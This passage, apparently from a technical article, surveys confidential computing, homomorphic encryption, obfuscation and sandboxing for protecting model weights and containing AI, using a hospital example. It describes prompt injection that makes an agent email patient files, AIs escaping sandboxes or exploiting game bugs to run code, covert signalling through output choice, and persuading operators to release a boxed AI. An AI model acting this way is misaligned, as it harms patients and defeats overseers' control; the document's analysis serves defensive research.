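| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, using a separate security chip or a software version of one | Adds 300 to 550 ms and a second component to attack |
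| Proof of Cloud | A group of independent organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks, such as visits to the site |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Depends on that organisation's physical security |

The table reflects the views of a competitor to the first four, and some of the drawbacks it lists are also benefits. A visit by an outsider is better evidence of where a server is than the owner's signature. In the example, the owner is the hospital. Its certificate would show that the server belongs to the hospital, which the builder already knows and is worried about.

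Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, so TEE Anchor doesn't claim to stop them. It can still prevent a theft at one customer from being used to forge requests in the names of all the others. Sardar and colleagues report a practical question from the standards discussions about how a verifier first learns the right identifiers. The builder could record them itself by buying the servers and registering their chips before shipping them.

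Blockchain operators have already taken this approach. They were especially exposed because some of their networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. The security company Hacken reports that Secret responded to the physical attacks by pausing new admissions, introducing a list of allowed machines and replacing its seeds. Phala, another project, announced that it would replace SGX with Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. That change would have given little protection against TEE.fail, an attack that broke TDX. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on Phala's own software.

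TEE.fail also targeted BuilderNet, an Ethereum service run by Flashbots. Flashbots says the attacks compromised none of its production systems, and it plans to admit only machines with proof that they are in approved data centres. Hacken notes that relying on cloud companies in this way makes physical attacks harder but brings back the need to trust those companies and their staff.

#### Revocation

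A chip maker can revoke a compromised machine's certificate only after someone discovers the compromise. Sardar pointed out that a hostile operator has no reason to report its own machine. Even after someone reports it, the chip maker may take time to act, so Sakurai lets an organisation revoke its own certificate without waiting.

The builder can also act more quickly by having its broker refuse to renew a suspicious customer's authorisation. But revocation and refusal only affect machines that still request authorisation. A thief who has decrypted the weights no longer needs the broker, and later revocation won't recover them.

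#### Better memory encryption

The lasting remedy is memory encryption that gives a different result on every write and detects old data. Intel once sold this in the version of SGX for personal computers, which mixed a changing value into each write and protected against replayed memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up these protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The older limit would be too small for the builder, since even a model with one billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes.

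Varying the ciphertext would stop an eavesdropper from building the kind of dictionary used in TEE.fail. Stopping DDRop would also require the processor to verify that every read returns the most recent write. Tracking the most recent writes across a terabyte of memory takes extra storage and traffic, and Sakurai notes that Intel discontinued the personal-computer version partly because of its performance.

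Existing servers can't gain either protection through an update. Intel has indicated that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, so the hospital would have to wait for new processors and then replace its machines. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix. Chuang and colleagues say it will still take research to encrypt memory on this scale without giving up the older guarantees, and they expect interposers to keep working for the foreseeable future.

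## Can encryption alone replace trusted hardware?

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) allows any computation on data without decrypting it, so the hospital's processor could run the model without ever handling readable weights. An interposer on its memory would then record nothing useful. Magri, Marsh and Gebheim (2026) present FHE as a secure alternative to TEEs, which give their users no cryptographic guarantee.

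Computing on encrypted data works mathematically, but in 2026 it slows a language model down by a factor of roughly 10,000. It also leaves open who should decrypt the answer. Indistinguishability obfuscation, the program-scrambling method that the full version of OML depends on, would in principle settle that question, but it would require far more computation.

### A small worked example

Cryptographers suggested in 1978 that FHE might be possible, but it took three decades for Craig Gentry to produce the first working scheme. His *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010) explains the idea with a simpler scheme that uses only whole numbers.

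The secret key is an odd number, p. To encrypt a bit, pick a small random number e, called the noise, which is even for a 0 and odd for a 1. Then pick a large random number q and compute

c = e + p × q

Anyone who knows p can find how far c is from the nearest multiple of p. That distance is e, and the bit is 1 if e is odd.

Suppose p is 101. Encrypting a 1 with e = 5 and q = 7 gives 712. Encrypting a 0 with e = 4 and q = 9 gives 913. Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply these ciphertexts:

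712 + 913 = 1,625 = (16 × 101) + 9, which decrypts to 1 because 9 is odd

712 × 913 = 650,056 = (6,436 × 101) + 20, which decrypts to 0 because 20 is even

Adding two ciphertexts correctly computes whether exactly one of the encrypted bits is 1, and multiplying them correctly computes whether both are 1. Any computation can be built from these two operations.

But the noise grows with each step. Multiplying the second result by 712 again raises the noise from 20 to 100. This is only 1 below the key, 101, so decryption treats the noise as −1 and gives 1 instead of the correct answer, 1 × 0 × 1 = 0.

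Gentry's solution is called bootstrapping. The key's owner publishes an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the worker uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise, if the decryption procedure is short enough not to exceed the noise limit on its own. The worker can repeat this as often as necessary, so noise no longer limits the length of the computation.

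The overhead comes from the size of the ciphertexts and from repeated bootstrapping. With the example settings in Gentry's article and a security level of 128, one encrypted bit would take about 4 gigabytes. Systems for neural networks now mostly use the CKKS scheme, which packs tens of thousands of approximate numbers into each ciphertext but still needs bootstrapping.

The worker can't skip irrelevant data either, since skipping it would reveal that it was irrelevant. Many large models save computation by using only some of their weights for each token, but an encrypted version would have to use all of them or reveal which ones it used.

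### Who decrypts the diagnosis?

FHE would suit the hospital best if the model stayed with the builder. The hospital would encrypt a scan under its own key and send it to the builder's server, which would run the model and return an encrypted diagnosis. The builder could not read the scan, and the hospital would never receive the weights. The hospital would still have to ask its lawyers whether an encrypted scan counts as a patient record sent abroad.

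Sealing the model on the hospital's own machine is harder. The builder would encrypt the weights under its own key, and the hospital could then run the model without reading them. But the diagnosis would also come out encrypted under the builder's key, so the hospital would have to send it to the builder to decrypt, and the builder would learn the result.

The hospital could hide the diagnosis from the builder by adding a secret random number to the encrypted diagnosis, then subtracting that number from the decrypted result. But the builder then couldn't tell what it was decrypting. A dishonest hospital could disguise pieces of the weights in the same way and get the builder to decrypt the whole model, piece by piece.

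The builder would therefore need proof that each ciphertext came from running the model on a scan. Verifiable computing, which Allen and colleagues list alongside TEEs as a kind of trusted computer, produces such proofs. Checking a proof usually takes much less work than repeating the computation, but producing one would add to the overhead of FHE.

### How fast encrypted language models run

In all the recent systems, the server can read the weights and the customer encrypts the prompt. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) timed the parts of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and added the times to get 97 seconds per output token. Bootstrapping accounted for 59% of that.

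Park, Park and colleagues (2026) got down to 33 seconds per token on eight gaming graphics cards, with a slightly smaller model, in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*. Their system accepts prompts of up to 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128, on the assumption that the rest isn't sensitive. A hospital could leave its general instructions unencrypted, but the 128 encrypted tokens would hold only about a hundred words of case notes.

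Other researchers have timed only the first stage, in which the model reads the prompt. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used their open-source system, Themis, to run all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a single GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the fastest single-GPU result in the table below, using software that automatically divides the job among the available GPUs.

| Measured by | Model | GPUs | Task | Time |
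|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 | Write one token | 33 s |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 A100 | Write one token | 97 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | Read 128 tokens | 366 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 | Read 128 tokens | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 | Read 128 tokens | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | 1 H100 | Process a whole text | 15.0 s |

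None of these papers compares its times with unencrypted use, so the comparison here is a rough estimate. To write one token, a GPU normally has to read all the weights once, which for Llama-3-8B is about 16 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 8 milliseconds. The 97 seconds that Yu and colleagues report is about 12,000 times as long. The same calculation for reading a prompt on one H100 gives a slowdown of up to 20,000 times. Running the model in a TEE usually slows it by 1% to 30%, and in bad cases roughly doubles the time.

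A 200-token report on a patient would take over five hours at 97 seconds per token. The hospital could still consider FHE for a much smaller model that gave a single score. With FHE, BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights, needs 15 seconds on one H100 and 5 seconds on eight. That delay is tolerable for a scan that a radiologist will not read until the afternoon.

These times are falling quickly. THOR, a 2025 system, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base on an A100, and TurboFHE ran the same published program on the same type of chip in 24.6 seconds. MOAI, another 2025 system, took 225 seconds on an A100 to read an eight-token prompt with Llama-3-8B.

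Memory has been as much of an obstacle as speed. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues calculate in *Cerium* (2025) that encrypted inference with Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes without compression. They stored the encoded weights in about a hundredth of the space without losing information, and cut the time to process a prompt to 43 seconds.

CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers around, so programmers have to replace functions such as exponentials with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range. Yu and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed on two standard tests. But Fan and colleagues set their ranges using samples of ordinary text, which they say cannot guarantee that every input will stay within them. Outside its range, a polynomial can be very inaccurate. A hospital would want to test the model on scans from unusual patients, since these are the most likely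 to produce numbers outside the range.

Even these times are too optimistic for the builder, because none of the figures above covers a language model whose weights are hidden from the machine that runs it. Fan and colleagues explicitly don't protect the server's weights. If the weights were encrypted too, almost every multiplication would involve two ciphertexts, which Park and colleagues describe as requiring much more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number.

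### Christiano's cryptographic box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed hidden weights for a different reason. He imagines that somebody has the code of a powerful AI that might be hostile. People would like to use its intelligence but are afraid to run it, because even a computer with no screen or network gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a very intelligent program could do with them.

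Christiano's answer is to run the AI under FHE, far away from the secret key:

1. Encrypt the AI, together with any data it needs, and run it for a fixed time.
2. Delete the AI and keep only its encrypted answer.
3. Run a checking program on the answer, also under encryption.
4. Decrypt one bit, which says whether the answer passed.
5. Decrypt the answer only if it did.

In the original version, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the checker tests whether that AI is "friendly", meaning it would reliably act in humanity's interest. If the second AI passes, the operators run it under encryption too and decrypt only its output.

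The argument for the box's safety relies on fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which is supposed to make an encrypted AI indistinguishable from an encrypted harmless program to anyone without the key. If the AI could make the computer heat up in a detectable pattern, an observer without the key could tell the two apart by watching the machine. An AI that could send such a signal would therefore have broken the encryption.

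One commenter suggested that the AI might get around this if it knew the public key, because it could encrypt random messages until one of the ciphertexts happened to spell something out. Christiano replied that encryption also uses secret random numbers, and that without them the AI can't predict what its ciphertexts will look like from outside. The operators must therefore protect these random numbers as well as the secret key.

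#### Cost

Christiano guessed in 2010 that a program in the box would run a couple of billion times slower, even on dedicated hardware, though he thought researchers might eventually reduce that to a factor of 100. The measured slowdowns of 10,000 to 20,000 times are far below his first figure, but they are for models with readable weights.

*FHE can't save us* (2024) estimates the overhead of fully homomorphic encryption at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and argues that cryptographic boxing is unlikely to arrive in time to matter, even with better hardware. A company that boxed its AI would also be competing with companies that didn't. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* thinks even a tenfold overhead would be too much, and that cheaper shielding against side channels would make more sense. The same commenter expects AI systems to cause trouble through ordinary,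 widespread use well before anyone has a transformative AI and uses it only in such a restricted way. This objection seems more serious to me, because faster encryption would not answer it.

#### The secret key

Somebody has to hold the key to decrypt the one bit, and that person could also decrypt an answer that failed the test. Christiano acknowledged this problem. He hoped the operators could destroy the original key and keep a restricted version that decrypted only approved answers, but he knew of no encryption scheme that offered one.

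The machine that uses the key is a weak point too. Christiano notes that computations with a secret key tend to leak some of the key as radiation, and a sufficiently capable AI might be able to recover it from sensor data. The box therefore still needs trusted hardware, but only one small device that occasionally decrypts a small amount of data, which is much easier to guard than a hall full of GPUs.

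#### The checker

The box depends on a program that can recognise a friendly AI, and nobody has one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied that people were very unlikely to be able to verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. He had in mind proofs that an AI would keep its programmers' good intentions as it modified itself, and checking a finished AI built by a hostile one would take much stronger proofs.

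Christiano answered that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so the AI could be made to supply a proof along with its answer. This helps only if someone can first state formally what the proof has to establish. Another commenter made the same point, saying that the difficulty lies in choosing the axioms.

The box looks much better for questions with simple checks. Christiano suggests asking for a short program that correctly predicts some physical data. A mathematical conjecture would also work. The AI would write a proof, the checker would verify it under encryption, and the operators would decrypt only the word "proved". They would then know the conjecture was true without reading anything the AI wrote.

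#### The permitted output

Once an answer leaves the box, the AI has some influence over the world. If a problem has several acceptable solutions, the AI chooses which one people get. With k equally acceptable solutions, that choice can carry log₂ k bits of information. If the operators asked for a drug molecule and a million candidates would pass the test, the AI could send about 20 bits through its choice, or pick a molecule with a harmful effect that the test didn't cover.

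Even an AI limited to a single bit of output still has a choice, because it can refuse to answer. One commenter suggested that a hostile AI might refuse, hoping its makers would try again with a similar AI and more computing power. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the AI would be using the output as its makers intended.

### A program that keeps its own key

Obfuscation would make possible the restricted key that Christiano wanted in 2010. Under FHE, a program's results are encrypted, and someone with the key has to decrypt them. An obfuscated program can contain the key, use it internally, and output readable results.

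Boaz Barak and colleagues had already proved that no method can scramble every program so that it reveals nothing except its answers. The weaker goal of indistinguishability obfuscation is that nobody should be able to tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, if both are the same size and always give the same answers.

Christiano's 2021 post, *Secure homes for digital people*, builds on this weaker promise. The digital person lives in a virtual home with private storage, controls what they see and hear there, and can pause themselves for as long as they like. The person obfuscates the home and their own mind as one program, then tries to destroy every unprotected copy. Whoever owns the computer can run the program but can't alter the home or read the person's thoughts.

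Obfuscation works on a fixed calculation that runs once and stops, whereas a person keeps going. Christiano therefore obfuscates a controller that performs one step at a time. It contains a secret key, sk, and the host stores the person's encrypted state between steps. Write S for the readable state, S′ for the encrypted and signed one, x for the input, y for the output, and C for the program that runs the person and the home. At step t, the host gives the controller S′ₜ and xₜ, and the controller does the following:

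1. Check that S′ₜ carries a valid signature made with sk.
2. Decrypt S′ₜ to get Sₜ.
3. Run one step: (Sₜ₊₁, yₜ) = C(Sₜ, xₜ).
4. Encrypt and sign Sₜ₊₁ to get S′ₜ₊₁.
5. Give S′ₜ₊₁ and yₜ to the host.

The signature stops the host from inventing a state, such as one in which the person has agreed to something they never did. The encryption stops the host from reading the state between steps. The host can still switch the program off or submit an old state whose signature is still valid, so the second half of the post adds a trusted counter.

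If a diagnostic model replaced the person, this would be a sealed container without a TEE. The hospital could run the model and read its answers, and the builder would not need to decrypt anything or check any attestation. But the broker could no longer refuse a key, unless the builder designed the controller to require fresh permission from outside.

#### Christiano's estimates of the cost

In 2021 Christiano estimated that obfuscation slows computation by a factor of something like 10 billion. At that rate, a token that normally takes 8 milliseconds to generate would take about two and a half years. Nobody appears to have run a language model under obfuscation, so there are no measurements to compare with his estimate.

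He suggested obfuscating only the controller and using less computationally demanding methods for the rest. Most of the computation could run under FHE, and the controller would check and decrypt the results. He guessed that the slowdown from FHE would eventually settle at 100 to 1,000 times, well below what researchers measured in 2026. If the controller only had to verify work done elsewhere, he could imagine an overhead closer to 2 times than 100, but that work would need some other protection to keep it private. For the whole system, he would not have been surprised by a final slowdown of 2 times and thought 10 or 10,000 times also quite plausible, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

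Even if obfuscation took little computation, the home's own software would still be open to attack. A host could try trillions of malicious inputs to find one that made the program reveal its code. Christiano thought this would be fatal with present-day software engineering unless the home was extremely simple. The host might also persuade the person to hand over their own code. A builder would face the first risk with any model that accepted free text or files from customers.

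### A kill switch made of keys

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes combining FHE and obfuscation to make an AI that people can disable everywhere at once. The AI's developers would train and run it entirely under encryption. They would split the key among n custodians, any m of whom could use it together through an obfuscated program that never showed them the whole key. The custodians would monitor the AI's inputs and outputs and destroy their shares if it misbehaved.

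Disabling the AI would require destroying n − m + 1 key shares, where n is the number of custodians, each holding one share, and m is the number of shares needed to use the key. With nine custodians and a threshold of five, destroying five shares leaves four, which is too few to encrypt a new input or read an output. This would disable every copy of the AI, including stolen ones, whereas an ordinary off switch stops only one machine.

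A commenter objected that a switch on the server-room wall, with keys for several people, would do nearly the same job. The commenter argued that the switch was never the weak part, because the AI could exploit a software flaw, threaten enough of the custodians, or be so helpful that nobody wanted to turn it off. Another commenter pointed out that the custodians must see the AI's decrypted output to judge its behaviour, which makes them the weakest part of the scheme. The proposal's author agreed, and said the scheme improves marginally on a physical switch and also makes theft harder.

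The author also claims that encryption keeps the AI from directly understanding the outside world, but this is wrong while the custodians are using the key. FHE gives the same results as ordinary computation, so an AI that reads an encrypted newspaper learns what is in it. The encryption hides the AI's thoughts from the host, but the AI can still understand whatever its custodians choose to show it. After they destroy the key, the AI can't receive anything new.

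### Terrisse's plan for perfect secrecy

All the FHE schemes above depend on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve in practice, and a superintelligence might solve it. At the end of 2023, Lysandre Terrisse proposed a box without this weakness. It uses a scheme by Min Liang based on the quantum version of the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing power can break if used correctly. Terrisse says programs would run at most three times slower.

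The scheme would need a quantum computer large enough to run the entire AI. Terrisse planned to write the box in OpenQASM, a programming language for quantum computers, and to prove its secrecy in Coq, a program that checks proofs. The project was at an early stage. Terrisse could so far use quantum computing to add 15 and 1, after studying it for about a month.

A commenter asked why anyone would run a superintelligence in a box that let nothing out. Terrisse answered that nobody should run one, but that if somebody did, it would be better inside a box than outside. Terrisse added that the box was not meant to make a superintelligence useful, and thought that even 65,536 bits of output would be far too many, since that is enough for 8,192 characters of persuasive text. The commenter also doubted that a formal proof was worth much as a goal in itself if it showed only that an AI with no way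 to communicate stays boxed.

Terrisse also doubted the box, giving a superintelligence about a 95% chance of finding a flaw in it even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that it was sound. The post gives a precedent from the Second World War, when the US military used a Bell Telephone machine, the 131-B2, to encrypt messages with one-time pads. The cipher's proof of secrecy was correct but did not cover the machine, which gave off electrical signals as it worked. In 1943 a researcher at Bell noticed that these signals revealed the original message.

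### What people would still have to trust

| Method | Who or what people no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | The host's administrators and software, if the TEE has no flaws | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the server | Usually 1% to 30% |
| FHE, with an encrypted prompt | The server's hardware and staff, as far as secrecy is concerned | The mathematics, the key holder's own machine, and the server's honesty in computing the answer | About 10,000 times |
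| Obfuscation | A separate key holder as well | Newer mathematics, flawless software, and something outside to prevent rewinding | About 10,000,000,000 times (2021 estimate) |
| Terrisse's quantum box | Any assumption that a mathematical problem is hard | The key holder, and the machine that does the encrypting | At most 3 times, on a large quantum computer |

FHE removes the problem that TEE.fail and DDRop exposed, since an interposer on the server would record only ciphertext. But Jayashankar and colleagues point out that FHE does not show that the server did the computation correctly, a guarantee that a working TEE provides. A builder could run a cheaper model on the hospital's encrypted scans, or return nonsense, and the hospital would have no cryptographic way to notice. The server can also see how long each input is and how many tokens the model writes.

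A hospital could combine both protections by running FHE inside a TEE. The encryption would keep the scans secret even if someone broke the TEE, and the attestation would show which program was running. FHE would still slow the computation down.

The mathematical assumptions also deserve some caution. CKKS depends on a problem about noisy equations, called ring learning with errors, which researchers believe is hard even for quantum computers. They haven't proved this, and AI is becoming good at looking for weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the timing is good because the world is just now choosing new encryption standards. In the best case, he expects the problems that survive to earn real confidence, but he allows that AI might undermine all of them.

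If that happened, a hospital could switch to a better scheme for future scans, but anyone who had kept the ciphertexts of earlier scans could read those scans.

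## Does a container that keeps people out also keep the AI in?

TEEs and encryption hide a model from the people around it but put few limits on what the model does. This matters more once the model can act. Suppose the builder's next product is an agent that reads scans and can also search the hospital's records, order tests and email other clinics. The hospital would be giving its passwords to a program it can't inspect.

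### Five ways to isolate a program

Programs reach the disk, the network and other hardware by sending requests, known as system calls, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In the table, an "ordinary container" is a software container made with tools such as Docker, not a sealed container.

| Technique | What it separates | Whom it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | A program's files, processes and connections from those of other programs | The program | Flaws in the kernel, which all containers on the machine share |
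| System-call filter | A program from kernel functions it doesn't need | The program | Flaws in the permitted functions, and misuse of them |
| Lightweight virtual machine | A program and its own kernel from the host's kernel | The program | Flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's memory and processor state from the host | The host | Whatever the program itself chooses to do, and side channels |
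| Air gap | A machine from all outside networks | Anyone or anything that needs a network | People who carry data in and out, radio emissions, and tampering on the machine itself |

*Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that ordinary containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. A system-call filter leaves a hostile program fewer kernel functions to attack. However, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, warns that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and offers it as a component for people who build sandboxes.

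A stricter option is gVisor, which puts a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, uses it so that an agent tricked into running a harmful command can't read other containers' files or take over the host. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection, which was negligible because the agent's model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

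A lightweight virtual machine gives each job its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds or less. *SideKernel* (2026) explains that a hostile agent would then have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. But *ClawLess* (2026) notes that this barrier also hinders useful work when an agent's task involves the host machine.

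With all these techniques, the machine's owner can still read the program's memory, which confidential virtual machines are designed to prevent. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe a misbehaving host as a new type of attacker that Linux's developers must consider. To escape a confidential virtual machine, a program still has to get past the barrier around any virtual machine, but encrypting the program's memory does not make that barrier stronger.

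The host also keeps control of processor time, memory and network bandwidth, and can withdraw them at any time. In security papers, this counts as a gap because the machine's owner can deny service. But it also helps keep an AI in, because the hospital can always switch off an agent it can't inspect, although that won't recall an email the agent has already sent.

An air gap would stop the email too, but it would also prevent most of the agent's useful work. It is also harder to maintain than it sounds. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) warns that developers may connect the machine to something to get around a technical problem, and that a program could send signals through the computer's radio emissions.

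### Confidential Containers

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that combines several of these barriers. It works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and all the pods on a machine normally share its kernel. With Confidential Containers, each pod instead runs in its own confidential virtual machine, according to the project's own account of its security, *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024).

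Confidential Containers builds on Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. With Kata alone, the host downloads the pod's software and passes it in, so the host can read it. Confidential Containers moves the download inside the TEE. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted software and, after attestation, gets the key from a broker called Trustee, which Red Hat (2026) describes as part of the same project. The host still has to send the virtual machine some commands, such as the one to start a container, and a policy inside the virtual machine can block them.

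Microsoft sells the two levels of protection separately in its Azure cloud. Its Pod Sandboxing feature runs each pod in its own virtual machine, so pods don't share a kernel, but it doesn't protect the pod from administrators. The confidential version adds that protection.

The makers acknowledge gaps in the protection. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum say a TEE doesn't protect data from an attacker who is already inside it, for instance through an unpatched flaw in the pod's software. They also exclude hardware side channels and a host that refuses to run the pod from the threats it covers. NVIDIA adds that applications using its version must secure their own network connections and storage.

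NVIDIA, like Pattern Labs and Anthropic, assumes that the model's owner, the data's owner and the machine's operator distrust one another. The operator fears that the workload contains malicious code, and encryption doesn't help with that. A hospital worried about the builder's agent would rely on the virtual machine around the agent to contain it.

### Permitted actions pass through the wall

An agent can do harm without breaking out of its container. Suppose a referral letter contains a hidden sentence telling the agent to email the patient's file to an outside address, a type of attack called prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it opens the file with its own password and sends it over an approved connection. The TEE works as designed throughout, which includes preventing the hospital's administrators from watching.

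*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys what confidential computing can do for agents. Confidential computing mainly protects against a malicious operator. It protects much less against an outsider who plants malicious text, because the agent can leak the data through its own answers and tool calls. The survey cites EchoLeak, a flaw found in 2025 that let a single malicious email make Microsoft's Copilot disclose sensitive data without the user doing anything.

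In ordinary software, programmers fix in advance which operations a piece of data can trigger. An AI agent decides what to do from the text it reads, and it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that someone has hidden in a document. Encryption keeps that text secret but doesn't determine whether the agent should obey it. Forough and colleagues note that encryption doesn't correct an agent's goals either.

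The usual remedy is to check each action before it happens. For example, Omega, a system for running agents on confidential-computing hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, checks every tool call against a written policy. Of the seven systems the survey compares, only Omega and AttestMCP directly protect tool calls from tampering, and none fully protects against stale data or side channels.

A policy also has to be general enough to let the agent work. The hospital could allow email only to a dozen named clinics, which would block the attack that uses the hidden sentence in the referral letter. But the agent could still send one of those clinics the wrong patient's file.

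#### A second sealed machine as gatekeeper

The program that enforces the policy needs protection from the agent. If both run in the same virtual machine, an agent that takes control of the machine can change the rules and edit the logs. After incidents in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposed running the agent and the enforcing program in separate confidential virtual machines.

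The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. It sends every file and network request to the second machine, the gatekeeper, which checks the request against the user's policy and carries it out if the policy allows. The gatekeeper also holds the real passwords. The agent gets fake ones, which the gatekeeper swaps for the real ones in approved requests, so an agent that found another way onto the network would have no working passwords. The gatekeeper logs the agent's activity in an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. It opens a new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has recorded that connection.

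Abdollahi and colleagues built this for Arm's version of confidential virtual machines. No commercial chip supported those machines yet, so the team estimated the slowdown on a small development board. File access and short network messages slowed by less than 15%, but network bandwidth fell by half or more. They expect this to make little difference to typical agents, but it could matter more to a hospital that moves large scans all day. A version for AMD or Intel servers would need those companies' cooperation.

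In the example, the hospital could write the gatekeeper's policy without seeing inside the agent's machine, so it could restrict the agent while the builder kept the weights secret. But Airlock doesn't check the purpose of an action that the policy permits, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or misuse of a remote service that the agent is allowed to use.

### The containment requirements of 2016

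Researchers were studying how to contain an AI before confidential computing became common. Babcock and colleagues wanted developers to be able to test an AI safely before they understood its abilities or motives. In their example, an AI trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game exploits bugs in the game, then in the software that runs it, and ends up running its own code on the server.

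They set out six requirements for a container. A TEE contributes to some of them:

| Requirement | What a TEE contributes |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels in or out | Attestation can show that the software permits only certain connections, but side channels remain |
| Logs that the AI can't alter | Protection from the host, but not from an AI that controls the virtual machine where the logs are |
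| Checks that shut the AI down if it misbehaves, and that it can't remove or study in detail | Nothing by itself: a check outside the TEE can't see in, and a check inside is within the AI's reach |
| Repeatable runs, with the same result from the same input | Proof that the same software was loaded, but not that it will behave the same way |
| A return to a clean state after each test | Good support, if every test starts a new virtual machine with empty memory and no saved files |
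| No communication between separate experiments | Separate encrypted memory, though side channels could still connect them |

Only the clean reset requirement is nearly met, and even that assumes the AI can't rewrite any device's firmware. A TEE matches the requirements poorly because it protects the program from the machine's owner, while Babcock and colleagues wanted protection from the program.

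No software available in 2016 met all six requirements, and an air gap did nothing to protect the logs or the test hardware. Babcock and colleagues therefore recommended several layers, with alarms in the outer layers to detect an AI that had broken through the inner ones. A follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), recommends combining as many different kinds of barrier as is practical, and a TEE could be one of them.

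The 2016 paper also sorts measures by how much they burden developers. It treats earlier proposals, including Christiano's cryptographic box, as "heavy" and argues that competitive projects would be unlikely to adopt them. Even a heavy container could fail if the AI persuaded an operator to let it out.

### When the seal shuts out inspectors

A container designed only to hold an AI in would look very different. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes running the model on some processor cores and its supervisor on others. The supervisor could pause the model at any moment, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time or cut its power. The model would have no physical connection to the supervisor's memory and could communicate only through channels the supervisor controlled. As a last resort, the operators could disconnect the network cables by remote control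 or flood the data centre.

Guillotine would need specially designed chips. It also uses attestation to check that the hardware is genuine before anyone loads a model onto it. Attestation can therefore prove either that a machine allows inspection or that it prevents it. But the builder of the diagnostic model could hardly accept Guillotine at the hospital, because a supervisor that can read all the model's memory can also copy its weights.

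A TEE hides the inside of a virtual machine even from the machine's owner. Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RealmEye*, point out that malicious software inside a confidential virtual machine can hide its activity and steal weights behind the same isolation that protects the machine. Their system, built on Arm's design, puts an inspection program in the trusted firmware beneath the virtual machine. The program reads the machine's memory and sends encrypted results to the owner. It can set its own inspection times, because a hostile host that knew the schedule could warn the malicious software to clean up first. In tests on Arm's simulator, it detected two methods that Diamorphine, a real piece of Linux malware, uses to hide itself. An earlier system, 00SEVen, offers similar inspection on AMD's chips.

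This kind of inspection works when one party owns everything in the virtual machine. In the hospital's container, the builder owns the weights and the hospital owns the scans, so if either received the inspection results, it might see the other's secrets. A regulator would see nothing unless the owner passed the results on. Looking for malware is also much easier than judging a model, because inspectors can compare a Linux kernel with a healthy one but have no similar reference for the billions of numbers in a model.

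### Running the audit inside the container

An inspector who can't take the model out could send the test in. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for an auditor and a builder who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor encrypts the test questions and the scoring program, and the builder encrypts the model. Both send them to a TEE whose software they have checked.
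2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the result.
3. The TEE publishes a single overall result, signed together with fingerprints of the model and the test.
4. When a customer later uses the model, each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score.

The builder never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

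The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so the researchers compressed the model to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and responses to toxic messages.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers, general knowledge | Toxic responses |
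|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no TEE, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| GPU, no TEE, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

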